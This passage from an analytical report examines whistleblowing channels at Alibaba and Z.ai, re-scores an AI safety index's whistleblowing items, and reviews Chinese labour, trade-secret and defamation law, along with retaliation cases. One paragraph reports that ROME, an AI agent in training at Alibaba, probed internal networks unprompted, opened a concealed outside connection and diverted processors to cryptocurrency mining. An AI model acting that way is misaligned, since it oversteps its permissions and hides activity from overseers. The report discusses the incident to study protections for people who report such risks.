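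Separate SEC rules require a foreign company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its top executives and finance officers, and to make the code available if it does. The SEC's definition requires such a code to promote prompt internal reporting of violations to a person identified in the code. At Alibaba, that person is the Compliance Officer. The one document for which the Index gave Alibaba credit therefore seems to result more from American securities law than from any decision about AI.

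### Would these channels take a safety report?

Suppose an engineer learns that managers have given a Chinese regulator false results from a security assessment. At Alibaba, this falls within the scope of both the old code, which covers violations of law, and the integrity page, which covers illegal behaviour by employees. Z.ai's channel is for bribery and corruption, so the case does not obviously belong there, although a sensible committee would presumably still consider an emailed report.

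Now suppose that nobody has broken a law, but the engineer thinks that a new model could help someone build a weapon and that the company has cut its testing short to beat a competitor. AI-specific whistleblowing provisions exist for this kind of case. Neither company's text clearly covers it, and neither company mentions AI safety in any of the whistleblowing passages described above. Alibaba's word "questionable" might be broad enough to include it, but an employee about to risk a career would want more certainty, and a grader should not give marks on the AI-specific items for general wording.

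A second weakness of Z.ai's channel is that the people who read the reports may not be independent. The company counts only four people as senior management. If the Sunshine Management Committee is drawn from that group, an employee who objects to a launch decision may be writing to the people who made it. Such a committee can work well enough when a salesperson has taken a kickback, because the senior managers are then the injured party, but they are more likely to have a conflict of interest in a dispute over safety.

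Alibaba's specialised department is better placed in this respect, but Alibaba does not state in these texts to whom the department reports or whether anyone in it understands AI. It also gives no deadlines, no right of appeal and no assurance that confidentiality agreements allow safety reports. No policy text can establish how far staff, after the dismissal in 2021, believe the promise of no retaliation.

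### Re-scoring the texts

The table gives estimated marks for the items these texts address. The Alibaba and Z.ai estimates are this reference's, not the institute's. They count only texts that cover the AI developer's staff, so they exclude the notice from Alibaba's international commerce arm. The institute's marks for other companies served as a guide. For example, the institute gave Mistral 2 for anonymous two-way contact because Mistral said it had an anonymous channel, so Z.ai gets 2 here for a similar statement. The institute, however, gave Z.ai 0 on every item.

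| Item | Alibaba, Index | Alibaba, estimate | Z.ai, estimate | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected persons | 2 | 6 | 2 | Alibaba protects any good-faith reporter but does not mention former staff; Z.ai does not define who is protected |
| Accessibility | 2 | 5 | 2 | Alibaba publishes its channels but not its full whistleblower rules; Z.ai publishes only a summary |
| Multiple channels | 2 | 4 | 3 | Alibaba offers a website and email; Z.ai offers email, plus boxes and meetings meant for suggestions |
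| Anonymous two-way contact | 0 | 0 | 2 | Z.ai promises anonymity but no secure way to reply |
| Scope | 7 | 7 | 2 | Alibaba covers breaches of law and of its code; Z.ai covers corruption |
| Confidentiality | 0 | 6 | 2 | Alibaba limits access to those who need to know; Z.ai promises anonymity only |
| Prohibited practices | 2 | 2 | 2 | Both ban retaliation without giving examples |
| Good faith | 0 | 6 | 0 | Alibaba asks for reasonable cause and good faith but does not mention honest mistakes |
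| Handlers | 0 | 4 | 0 | Alibaba protects people who assist an investigation |
| Impartial recipient | 2 | 4 | 2 | Alibaba has a specialised department; Z.ai has a committee of senior managers |
| Investigators | 0 | 2 | 2 | Both have investigative staff, with no sign of AI expertise |
| Training | 0 | 3 | 2 | Both train staff in business ethics, but not clearly in whistleblowing |
| **Total out of 10** | **0.5** | **1.4** | **0.6** | The other 17 items stay at 0 |

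The totals are again the averages of the five group averages:

Alibaba: (2.75 + 2.57 + 1.20 + 0.60 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.42

Z.ai: (1.38 + 0.57 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.63

Another grader could easily differ by a mark or two on any of these items. If every nonzero estimate were two marks lower or higher, Alibaba's total would fall between 0.8 and 2.1, and Z.ai's between 0.0 and 1.2. The case for raising Alibaba's score is therefore fairly strong, but Z.ai's gain depends on how much credit a grader gives for a summary.

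Nearly half of Alibaba's gain comes from three promises that the institute scored at zero: confidentiality, good faith, and protection for people who assist an investigation. With a score of 1.4, Alibaba would move ahead of xAI but remain more than three points behind Meta. Overlooked documents explain only a small part of the gap, and most of it comes from items that neither company has written down, including all four AI-specific ones.

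Z.ai's ESG report may affect its transparency indicator and letter grade more than its quality score. Outsiders can now read part of the company's whistleblowing arrangements, which puts it in the institute's second transparency tier, "fragments public", instead of the first. On whistleblowing alone, the institute's description of a D in governance fits Z.ai better than the F it received.

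## Protection from retaliation under Chinese labour law

China has no general whistleblower statute, but it has rules for people who report particular problems, such as breaches of labour law, unsafe workplaces or defective medicines. Any employee can also challenge a dismissal that has no legal ground. The Future of Life Institute tells its panel that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, which is nearly right for AI safety but too broad for Chinese law as a whole. An engineer who reports a dangerous model would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of dismissal, under which the employer's motive hardly matters.

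Private companies generally have no duty to run a reporting channel either. *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China*, a guide for employers by the international law firm CMS, states without qualification that there is no such duty. World Law Group's *2024 WLG Whistleblower Guide* (2025) lists exceptions for companies owned by the central government and for listed companies. The duty on listed companies comes from the 2008 internal control standard, which does not currently bind Alibaba Group, Z.ai or DeepSeek because none is listed on the mainland.

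### Which reports have legal protection

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, describe baseline protection for employees who report illegal employment practices, and more explicit rules for work safety, food and drugs, and securities. Those rules generally protect insiders who report illegal conduct or major risks in good faith, but not anyone who organised the wrongdoing. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation of each rule.

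| Rule | Reports it covers | What the reporter gets | Would it cover a report about a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour Law, Articles 88 and 101 | Breaches of labour law | The authorities can fine an employer that retaliates | No |
| Labour inspection regulation (2004), Article 30 | Reports to labour inspectors | An order to the employer to put things right, then a fine | No |
| Labour Law, Article 56; Labour Contract Law, Article 32 | Dangers to life and health at work | A right to report, with no penalty attached for retaliation | Only if the model endangers people at work |
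| Work Safety Law, Article 54 | Problems with the company's work safety | A ban on dismissal and on cuts to pay or benefits | Only if the model endangers people at work |
| Market regulation reward measures (2021) | Major violations, such as unsafe food, drugs or industrial products | A reward of up to 1 million yuan | Rarely |
| Drug and medical device notice (2025) | Serious quality and safety problems | A reward | Only if the model is part of a medical device |
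| Securities whistleblower provisions (2025) | Illegal securities and futures activity | A reward | Only if the company also misled investors |
| State Council guiding opinions (2019) | Serious violations and major risks | Nothing to claim in court | In its wording, yes |

The retaliation clause in the Labour Law does not cover a report to the internet regulator about falsified test results. Article 101 allows the labour authority or another "relevant department" to fine an employer that retaliates against people who report, and it does not specify what the report must be about. But Article 88 gives people the right to report breaches of labour law, and Article 87 describes the other departments as supervising employers' compliance with that law.

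Even where the clause applies, the penalty is small. CMS's *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026) explains that under the inspection regulation, the labour authority first orders the employer to correct the retaliation and, if the employer ignores the order, fines it between 2,000 and 20,000 yuan. A well-paid AI engineer may earn 20,000 yuan in two weeks, and the fine goes to the state.

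Article 56 of the Labour Law gives workers the right to criticise and report "acts" that endanger life and health, whereas the Labour Contract Law mentions only working conditions. An engineer could argue that releasing a model that helps people make a biological weapon is such an act. This would stretch the article, which belongs to a chapter about workplace accidents and occupational disease.

The Work Safety Law gives the strongest protection in the table because it expressly forbids a company to dismiss people for reporting its safety problems. It covers production safety, which concerns accidents such as fires, explosions and injuries from machinery. An engineer who warned that warehouse robots controlled by a model might crush somebody would have a good claim to its protection, but someone who warned about a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry probably would not.

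The bans on retaliation in the table do not cover every report that AI safety advocates want to protect. For example, the Future of Life Institute records that ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba was training, began probing internal networks without being instructed to. It opened a concealed connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers described it in a paper. If a manager had suppressed the finding and an engineer had reported it, the bans would not have applied, because nobody's wages or physical safety were at stake. The Cybersecurity Law lets people report threats to network security and requires the authorities to keep their identity confidential, but it does not prohibit employers from dismissing them.

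The reward schemes have similar limits. Under the market regulation measures, the violation must be serious enough to lead to consequences such as a shutdown, a lost licence or a prosecution. The regulator must not already know about the violation, and it pays only after confirming the report and closing the case. According to the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*, the drug and device notice is aimed at insiders, including people who left the company within the past year, but these insiders must report under their real names. A reward may help someone who loses their job, but it does not stop the employer from ending the contract.

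The State Council's 2019 opinions on supervising businesses come closest to covering AI. They call for systems for "whistleblowers" and internal informants, with generous rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations or major hidden risks. A dangerous model could well count as a major hidden risk. But the opinions are a policy document addressed to ministries and provincial governments, so they give an employee no claim against an employer. No AI regulator seems to have turned them into a rule that protects an engineer's job.

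Criminal law adds little protection. The main offence of retaliating against people who report wrongdoing applies to state officials who abuse their power. A separate offence covers company heads, but only when they retaliate against accountants or statisticians who resist breaches of accounting or statistics law.

### How a dismissal proceeds

Employers in China, unlike those in most of the United States, cannot dismiss an employee without a reason. A company that wants to dismiss an engineer who told a regulator that it falsified a safety test therefore needs one of the grounds in the Labour Contract Law. China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* (2012) gives the law's Chinese text and an English translation.

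Article 39 allows an employer to dismiss an employee for fault without notice or severance. The grounds include serious breach of company rules, serious neglect of duty that causes major loss, and criminal liability. Article 40 allows dismissal with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay when the employee cannot return to work after illness or remains incompetent after training or a transfer, or when a major change in circumstances has made the contract impossible to perform. Article 41 covers mass redundancies.

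The employer in this example would most likely give serious breach of company rules as the ground for dismissal. Mao Jing (2017), in *报复性解雇认定标准及法律责任之构造* ("Standards and legal liability for retaliatory dismissal"), calls this the classic pretext for retaliation in China and cites another scholar who compares it to a big basket that can hold almost anything. Breach of confidentiality is an obvious violation for an employer to allege under this ground.

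Article 42 bars employers from using Articles 40 and 41 to dismiss certain employees, such as pregnant women, people on medical leave and long-serving staff close to retirement. Whistleblowers are not on the list, although its final item covers cases specified in other laws, which could include the Work Safety Law. Adding whistleblowers by name would give them little extra protection, because Article 42 does not prevent dismissal for fault under Article 39.

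The dispute then goes through several stages:

1. **Notice to the union.** The employer must tell the trade union its reasons before the dismissal, consider the union's opinion and reply in writing. The union can object but has no veto. In Beijing, where Z.ai is based, the employer has had to give these reasons five working days ahead since 1 May 2026, according to Llinks Law Offices' *Llinks Corporate Compliance & Legal Alert (April 2026)* (2026). If the company has no union, it must notify the higher-level one.
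2. **Arbitration.** The employee normally has one year to apply to a labour arbitration commission. Mediation inside the company is optional.
3. **Court.** Either side can generally sue within 15 days of receiving the award if it disagrees with the result.
4. **Remedy.** If the dismissal was unlawful, the employee can ask for the job back or take compensation at twice the normal severance rate.

Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since 2021, the employer bears the burden of proof in a dispute over a dismissal. The employer would have to show which rule the engineer broke, that the rule was validly in force and that the breach was serious. If it cannot, the engineer wins without proving retaliation.

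But if the company proves a serious breach, it does not also have to prove that the breach was its real reason. By contrast, the EU directive behind many of the Index's criteria presumes retaliation once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm. The employer then has to prove otherwise.

The engineer may also need company documents as evidence. In a case that the Shanghai High People's Court published in April 2026, an employer accused a former employee of infringing its trade secrets by submitting internal documents in a labour dispute. The court rejected the claim. Llinks Law Offices reports that the documents were mostly for internal management and gave the company no direct competitive advantage, and that the employee had not spread them further. Safety test results for an unreleased model are more likely to have commercial value, so an AI engineer could not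 count on the same outcome.

### What the procedure leaves open

An employer can avoid much of this process by waiting for the employee's contract to expire. Many Chinese employment contracts run for a fixed term, and a company needs no legal ground to decline to renew the first one, although it owes ordinary severance. After two consecutive fixed-term contracts, an employee who wants to stay can generally insist on a permanent one. Newer staff are therefore less protected, and many AI companies have a lot of them because they have grown quickly. Employees on probation, which can last up to six months, also risk dismissal for not meeting the hiring conditions, although the employer must prove that they did not meet them.

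People who work at the company without being its employees have even less protection. A staffing agency is the legal employer of the workers it supplies, and the AI company can send them back to the agency on the grounds of fault or incompetence described above. Independent consultants have no employment contract to protect.

Employers can also retaliate without dismissing the employee. Changes to the contract require the employee's written agreement, which gives some protection against demotion or a punitive transfer. A Shenzhen court applied this rule in the case of Ding, a cement worker who refused his employer's order to move to a distant branch. He left and received more than 70,000 yuan in severance. Ding had not reported anything, but the same reasoning could help a whistleblower. It would help less if a researcher kept the same title and salary but lost access to computing power or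 was taken off important projects.

### What an unlawful dismissal costs

Ordinary severance is one month's pay for each year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one adds half a month's pay. A month's pay is the employee's monthly average over the previous 12 months. If that average is more than three times the local average wage, the law caps it at three times the local average and counts at most 12 years of service.

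Suppose the engineer earns 60,000 yuan a month and has worked for the company for four years and seven months, which counts as five years. If the local average wage is 12,000 yuan a month, the cap is 36,000 yuan.

Ordinary severance: 5 × 36,000 = 180,000 yuan

Compensation for unlawful dismissal: 2 × 180,000 = 360,000 yuan

| What happens | What the engineer gets |
|---|---|
| The company proves serious misconduct | Nothing |
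| The company lets a first fixed-term contract expire and does not offer another | 180,000 yuan |
| The dismissal is unlawful and the engineer does not return | 360,000 yuan |
| The dismissal is unlawful and the engineer returns | The job, normally with back pay |

The 360,000 yuan equals six months of the engineer's actual pay. Without the cap, the engineer would get 600,000 yuan. Even after 20 years at the company, the engineer would get no more than 864,000 yuan, or a little over 14 months' pay. The formula is based on wages, so it probably leaves out unvested shares, which at a fast-growing AI developer can be worth more than the salary.

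The cap does not affect lower-paid staff. A data tester on 9,000 yuan a month who had worked for two years and four months would get 2 × 2.5 × 9,000 = 45,000 yuan, or five months' pay.

Neither sum is much of a deterrent to a company that has just raised billions of dollars. Dismissing the engineer unlawfully costs it only 180,000 yuan more than paying ordinary severance. Mao argues that China should allow punitive damages for retaliatory dismissal, as some American statutes do, because the employer harms the public as well as the employee.

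Reinstatement is the more serious remedy on paper. The employee can choose it unless the contract can no longer be performed. Under a 2025 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, this exception can cover a contract that expires during the proceedings, so an employer can benefit from delay. An engineer who returns may find the manager named in the report still in charge. Mao observes that even in the United States reinstatement works poorly without outside supervision, since an employer can find another excuse to dismiss the person or can move them to a worse post.

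### Where the law firms disagree

The guides that foreign companies consult seem to contradict each other. An undated CMS guide says that Chinese labour law has no statutory protection aimed at preventing the dismissal of whistleblowers. Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowing in China* (2022) calls the absence of protection a "prevalent myth" and lists penalties for employers, reinstatement with back pay, and double severance. A CMS newsletter from January 2026 also says that Chinese law prohibits retaliation.

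These sources conflict mostly because they address different questions. The CMS guide covers whether the law specifically prohibits dismissing employees for whistleblowing. The Labour Contract Law does not, but the Work Safety Law does, which the guide overlooks. The CMS newsletter covers whether the authorities can punish retaliation, which they can if the report concerned labour law. Clifford Chance is right that a dismissed whistleblower may get the job back or double severance, but the same is true of any employee dismissed without a valid ground. For an AI engineer, the CMS guide describes the risk better, and Clifford Chance's list fairly describes what the engineer might recover.

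The difference became decisive in two cases that Mao discusses, both of which ended in 2016 or later with the employer's victory on appeal.

The first case concerned Lu Yonghua, a security guard who had worked for a neighbourhood committee in Dongguan since 2005. For long periods he was the only guard on duty and had no days off all year. He repeatedly asked for overtime pay, holiday pay and other benefits, and the committee refused. On 31 October 2014 he applied for arbitration, and on 8 December the committee ended his employment. Two courts held the dismissal lawful. Mao does not explain which ground they accepted, so the case is weak evidence about the judges' reasoning. It does show that an employee can lose even when dismissed less than six weeks after filing a formal labour claim.

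The second case is closer to an internal report at an AI company. Zhang Yan had worked at the Shanghai office of an American trademark association since 2004. In 2014 the staff fell out with a new chief representative, who they felt gave unreasonable and impossible instructions. They complained to the association's board about that person and the chief executive, and the office then dismissed all of them. The court upheld Zhang's dismissal because she had missed deadlines, refused assignments and attended a meeting after being told to stay away. Mao regards this as plain retaliation. But if the court's findings are right, an employer might have dismissed someone for this conduct even without a complaint to the board. The Chinese courts had no test for deciding whether such a dismissal was retaliation or a response to misconduct.

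American courts have had to develop a test for whether a dismissal is retaliatory when the employer may have had more than one reason for it. Mao describes three versions, using the example of an employee who is often late and is dismissed after filing an injury claim. The loosest version treats the dismissal as retaliatory if the claim was one important reason for it, and the strictest does so only if the claim was the sole reason. Most courts use the middle version and ask whether the employer would have dismissed the employee for lateness even if there had been no claim.

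Neither Chinese case involved a danger to the public, and both are about a decade old. A court today might have more sympathy for an engineer who had exposed a serious risk. But the statutory grounds for dismissal have not changed since, and a careful employer would still present the dismissal as a matter of confidentiality or performance.

### What a company can promise

A promise that goes beyond the statutes helps a dismissed engineer most if it appears in the company's internal rules or the employment contract.

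Under Article 4 of the Labour Contract Law, a company must discuss rules that directly affect employees' interests with a staff congress or all staff. It must then consult the union or staff representatives on an equal footing before finalising the rules, and publish them to employees or inform them individually. The Fujian Department of Human Resources and Social Security lists the subjects this process covers, including pay, working hours, safety and health, training, and labour discipline.

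Whistleblowing is not on the list, and CMS advises that companies need not involve employees when they set up a reporting system. This may be correct for a simple hotline, but a serious policy also threatens to punish managers who retaliate, which makes it a matter of labour discipline. Those managers are usually employees too, so the company needs a legal ground to dismiss them. If it skipped the consultation, a manager could argue that the rule against retaliation was never validly adopted. A company that wants to be able to enforce its pledge should therefore go through the full process.

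The Supreme People's Court interpretation that governs the burden of proof also allows courts to rely on such rules. If the rules conflict with the individual contract, the employee can ask the court to apply the contract. A no-retaliation promise is therefore safest in both the rules and the contract, since a later change to the rules would not remove it from the contract.

An employer probably could not escape its own promise by arguing that it had never consulted its staff, because the consultation requirement exists to protect employees and the law requires good faith from both sides. An employee would find it harder to show that the promise was addressed to them. Z.ai's promise of protection appears in a report for shareholders, and a court could treat it as a description of the company's practices. Alibaba's is in a group policy that covers all its consolidated companies, which is better,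 but an engineer's contract is with only one company. It would help to know whether that company adopted the policy under its own name and consulted its own staff.

If the engineer meets these requirements, a valid rule that promises to protect good-faith reporters from any form of retaliation, as Alibaba's policy does, should defeat a dismissal in which the alleged misconduct is the report itself, such as going over a manager's head. The company can hardly claim that the engineer seriously broke its rules by doing something those rules protect. But such a rule would not have helped Zhang Yan much, because the employer in that case relied on missed deadlines and refused work.

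To help in a case like hers, the rule has to deal with mixed motives. A company could promise not to dismiss or demote anyone who has made a report unless it can show that it would have done the same without the report. This promise would turn the middle of the American tests into a company rule, and it fits Chinese procedure quite well because the employer already has to prove its grounds for dismissal. The company could also require someone outside the employee's management chain to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently made a report. An arbitrator could then easily check whether that approval was given. No court in the cases above had to apply such a promise, so the view that it would be enforceable is a prediction from the general rules.

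Other gaps are easier to close because they mostly involve money or time. A company can agree to base compensation on actual salary instead of the capped figure, to let shares continue vesting during a dispute, and to offer to renew a reporter's expiring fixed-term contract unless it has an unrelated reason not to. Contractors and former staff need these promises in their own agreements, because internal labour rules do not ordinarily extend to them. The Labour Contract Law restricts the penalties that an employee can owe an employer, but it allows companies to promise staff more than the minimum.

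The labour authorities may also have a role if the rule was properly adopted, because Article 74 has them supervise company rules that directly affect employees and how the company carries them out. An engineer who suffered retaliation for an AI safety report could therefore complain to the labour inspectors that the company had ignored its own rule. If the company then retaliated for that complaint, the engineer would have a much better argument for protection under Article 101 than one based on the original report about the model.

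## Clauses and lawsuits that keep employees quiet

A company can keep staff quiet without firing them by threatening to sue them for revealing a secret or damaging its reputation. One of the Index's quality items addresses part of this problem by scoring companies on whether they state that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google 9 out of 10 on this item and OpenAI 7. The other six companies, including Meta and all three Chinese developers, got 0.

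A Chinese company that wrote such a statement would need to cover more than NDAs and non-disparagement clauses. Chinese law can bind employees to confidentiality without an NDA, and a company can take legal action against a critic who never signed a non-disparagement clause.

### Confidentiality and non-compete terms

Article 23 of the Labour Contract Law allows an employer to put confidentiality terms in the employment contract. *Employment 2025*, a guide by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons (Liang, Liu et al., 2025), explains that the employer can define confidential information in the agreement as it sees fit and need not pay staff to keep it secret. A contract could therefore list safety test results, internal complaints and even the existence of an investigation as confidential.

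The law is stricter about what the employer can demand after a breach. Article 25, in China Justice Observer's translation, generally forbids agreements on "payment of penalty by the employee for breach of contract". On the usual reading, the only exceptions are for leaving early after professional training that the company paid for and for breaking a non-compete. An employer that sues over a broken NDA has to prove its loss. If an engineer told a journalist that a model had failed a biosecurity test, the company might have to show which customers left as a result.

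A non-compete bars a former employee from joining a competitor or starting a competing business. It can bind only senior managers, senior technical staff and others with confidentiality duties, and it can last at most two years after they leave. The company must pay them monthly during that time.

Morgan Lewis' *Noncompetes in China* (2025) describes how the rules changed that year. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since September 2025, courts should reject a non-compete for someone who had no access to the company's secrets, and narrow one that is broader than those secrets justify. The labour ministry then issued non-binding guidelines, under which the monthly payment for a non-compete should generally be at least 30 percent of the employee's average pay, or 50 percent if the non-compete lasts longer than a year. The penalty for a breach should not exceed five times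 the total payment. Morgan Lewis expects the guidelines to be useful in Beijing and Shanghai, which have no statutory amounts of their own.

For an engineer who earns 60,000 yuan a month, the guidelines give these figures:

| | One year at 30 percent | Two years at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment to the engineer | 18,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
| Total payment | 216,000 yuan | 720,000 yuan |
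| Highest penalty for a breach | 1.08 million yuan | 3.6 million yuan |

The company can also reclaim what it has already paid. The larger penalty is ten times the 360,000 yuan the same engineer might receive for an unlawful dismissal.

Although a non-compete does not forbid anyone to speak, a company could use it to keep employees quiet. It could release a departing engineer in exchange for silence, or enforce the non-compete only against people who have criticised management. A job at a university, a regulator or a nonprofit that tests models should normally fall outside the non-compete, because these organisations do not compete with the developer.

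### Trade secrets

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that is not public and that its owner takes steps to protect. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids businesses from revealing trade secrets in breach of a confidentiality duty, and Article 10 extends the ban to individuals, including employees. A revision that took effect in October 2025 kept the ordinary fine at 100,000 to 1 million yuan. For serious cases, it doubled the minimum to 1 million yuan and kept the maximum at 5 million (Wei, 2025, *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*).

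The company can also sue for its losses or for the employee's gains. If the employee acted intentionally and the case is serious, a court can award up to five times that amount. If neither the losses nor the gains can be established, the court can award up to 5 million yuan. The burden of proof is also less favourable to the employee than in a dismissal dispute. Once the company has presented initial evidence of its secrecy measures and of the infringement, the employee has to show that the information was not a trade secret.

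The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces these provisions, issued detailed rules that took effect in June 2026. National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) gives an English translation. Under Article 7, data from failed experiments can have commercial value, so the results of a failed safety test may well be a trade secret. Under Article 12, an employer can impose confidentiality through its internal rules, without a contract. A company that cancelled all its NDAs would therefore still have a claim against an employee who revealed its trade secrets.

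The rules also affect how a whistleblower gathers evidence. An employee who sends trade secrets to a private email or cloud account without permission has obtained them improperly, even if they never show them to anyone. A journalist or AI safety organisation that publishes a trade secret, knowing that an employee broke a confidentiality duty to provide it, also infringes it.

Under Article 15, lawfully disclosing trade secrets to state bodies generally does not count as infringement if the purpose is to expose illegal acts, safeguard national security or protect the public interest. Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations, China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026) calls this exception "whistleblower protection". The exception is probably the closest Chinese rule to the Index's item on NDAs.

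Morgan Lewis treats the three purposes as alternatives, and the official Chinese wording supports this, because the list ends with a word meaning "and so on". An engineer who believes that a legal model could help someone build a weapon could therefore rely on the public interest alone. National Law Review's translation, however, joins the purposes with "and", which could suggest that a report has to serve all three.

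But the exception covers only the disclosure, so the company could still object to an earlier download to a private account. It also does not stop the company from dismissing the engineer or suing for breach of contract. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) criticizes commentators for calling the new rules "regulations", a term for higher-ranking instruments. An engineer sued over an NDA could cite Article 15 but would be safer with a right from a national law, because the rules rank lower.

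### Non-disparagement clauses in China

Chinese employers use non-disparagement clauses. *Restrictive Covenants in China*, from L&E Global, an alliance of employment law firms, lists them as an example of what employment contracts and separation agreements may include. According to Mayer Brown's *China* (2024), the non-compete is the only post-employment restriction that Chinese labour law expressly regulates, but employers and employees can agree on others. Liang and colleagues advise that employers can impose "non-defamation" duties by contract or company policy and claim compensation for losses if an employee breaks them.

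It is much less clear how often Chinese courts enforce these clauses. No leading case seems to have decided whether an employer can use one to stop an employee from giving a truthful warning about public safety. A court might reject that use as contrary to public order, but an employee who relied on this would be taking a risk.

A ban on defamation covers false statements, which the general law already restricts, whereas a ban on disparagement can cover true ones. In a Chinese contract, a grader should check whether the clause bans *dihui* (诋毁), which means to slander or vilify, or *fumian yanlun* (负面言论), "negative remarks", which can include an engineer's accurate description of a test result.

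Article 25 of the Labour Contract Law should prevent an employer from attaching a fixed penalty to either kind of clause in an employment contract. Employers may be able to avoid this rule by using share plans, because Chinese courts have sometimes treated those plans as ordinary commercial contracts. To judge whether a company could repeat OpenAI's threat to take back equity, a grader should therefore ask for the share plan as well as the exit agreement.

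### What an employee cannot sign away

Article 26 of the Labour Contract Law voids terms that conflict with higher-ranking law or exclude an employee's rights. Simmons & Simmons' *Whistleblowing in the People's Republic of China* (2015) gives a clear example of the second kind: an employee cannot agree in advance not to complain to the labour bureau. The same reasoning should protect the rights to report dangerous working conditions and to report crimes to the police.

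The right to report under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law may be more useful to an AI engineer. Article 9 forbids false or misleading commercial claims about a product's performance or quality, and Article 20 gives everyone the right to report suspected violations to the market regulator. If a developer advertised a model as having passed safety tests that it had failed, an employee could report this, and an NDA should not be able to stop them. The regulator must keep the reporter's identity confidential. If the reporter gives their real name and provides evidence, the regulator must also promptly tell them what it has done.

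This right comes from a national law, so it is a stronger defense against an NDA than the trade-secret exception alone. It would not help an engineer whose company had made no public claims about its model's safety.

### What a company can give up

A company can go further than the law requires by waiving its own contractual claims and permitting particular disclosures of its own trade secrets. An employee infringes a trade secret by breaking the owner's confidentiality requirements, so a disclosure the owner permits is not an infringement, and the market regulator should have no grounds to punish it either.

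A narrow permission of this kind probably would not weaken the company's trade secrets, even if managers worry that it might. The law requires reasonable protective measures rather than complete secrecy. The company could name the recipients and limit the permission to what they need to assess the danger.

The permission cannot cover information that belongs to others, such as a customer's data or a supplier's chip design. It has no effect on state secrets, and it cannot waive an executive's personal right to sue for defamation.

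For the Index, a good waiver would cover NDAs, company confidentiality rules and exit agreements. It should also apply to agreements that former staff have already signed, in line with the institute's track-record guidance. The company could commit to this without renegotiating each agreement, since it would only be giving up its own claims.

### Going public without having signed anything

CMS correctly notes that Chinese statutes do not expressly forbid employees to disclose misconduct to the public, as long as they respect other people's legitimate rights, such as privacy. This still leaves broad grounds for a lawsuit. The trade-secret exception covers reports to state bodies but does not mention the press, and the Civil Code gives both companies and individuals a right to their reputation.

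The Civil Code protects people who report news or scrutinise conduct in the public interest, unless they invent or distort facts, fail to check seriously inaccurate information from others, or use insulting language. An engineer who posts an accurate warning about a model could invoke this protection, but the documents that prove the warning true may be trade secrets. The engineer could be sued for making an unsupported claim if they withhold the documents, or for revealing trade secrets if they publish them.

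The Anti-Unfair Competition Law has its own ban on commercial defamation, with fines of up to 5 million yuan. The ban applies only to people and organisations that do business and, unlike the trade-secret article, has no clause extending it to everyone else. It therefore does not cover an ordinary employee, but it could cover a former employee who has founded a rival company. The 2025 revision widened the ban from attacks on competitors to attacks on any business, and added a ban on instructing others to spread false information. In serious cases, inventing and spreading falsehoods that damage a company's commercial reputation is also a crime.

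A company can also ask a platform to remove a post, which is usually quicker than going to court. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has run repeated campaigns against online content that harms businesses, targeting false stories and people who demand money to take down negative posts. Stopping extortion is a reasonable aim, but a platform that receives a complaint has little way to check an anonymous engineer's claim about an unreleased model, so it is safer for the platform to delete the post.

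These rules affect the Index's public disclosure item, for which Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and every other company 0. A Chinese company could promise not to sue or discipline someone who made an otherwise lawful public disclosure after other channels had failed, but it could not promise that the disclosure would stay online or that the authorities would take no action against the person.

### Alibaba in 2021

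The best-documented case at a Chinese company in the Index involved sexual assault rather than AI. An Alibaba employee surnamed Zhou complained internally that her manager and a client had assaulted her on a business trip to Jinan. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company ignored her complaints. She made the accusation public in August 2021, and her post spread rapidly on Alibaba's intranet and Chinese social media.

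Alibaba then dismissed the manager. Its chief executive at the time, Daniel Zhang, called the incident "shameful" and promised zero tolerance for harassment. Li Yonghe, a vice president, resigned over the scandal. But the company also dismissed ten employees who had publicised the case internally.

In November 2021 Alibaba dismissed Zhou herself for "spreading false information" and "damaging the company's reputation". The institute notes that Zhang did not respond to this retaliation. In December Li sued her for defamation. He denied ignoring her complaint and claimed that her public accusations had harmed his reputation.

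The criminal proceedings supported part of her account. Police detained the manager for 15 days, but prosecutors concluded that his conduct was not a crime. In June 2022 a court in Jinan sentenced the client to 18 months in prison for forcible indecency.

Neither Alibaba nor Li needed an NDA or a non-disparagement clause to act against Zhou. Alibaba treated harm to its reputation as misconduct, and Li relied on a right that belongs to every individual. The Index's item requires only a statement that NDAs cannot block safety reports, and such a statement would not have helped Zhou. She would have needed a promise that the company would not discipline or sue anyone for a good-faith public statement made after internal complaints had failed.

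Alibaba's current integrity policy would probably not have protected her public post either, because the policy describes reports to the company's own channels. It might have protected her earlier complaints if they had gone to the right department.

A company has fewer options when an executive, rather than the company, sues an employee. It cannot waive the executive's claim, but it can refuse to pay for the lawsuit and promise to cover the legal costs of an employee who reported in good faith.

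### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed when she left. After she published a memoir, *Careless People*, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. Meta argues that she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, accused the company of trying to "silence and punish" Wynn-Williams. In 2026 Wynn-Williams's lawyer said that he too was barred from promoting the book.

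| | Alibaba | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | A current employee, in an online post | A former director, in a memoir |
| Legal basis | Company discipline, then an executive's defamation claim | A non-disparagement agreement |
| Who decided | Alibaba decided on the dismissal; the defamation claim went to court | A private arbitrator |
| Consequence | Loss of her job, and a lawsuit | $50,000 for each breach |
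| Could the truth be a defence? | In principle, yes | Generally not |

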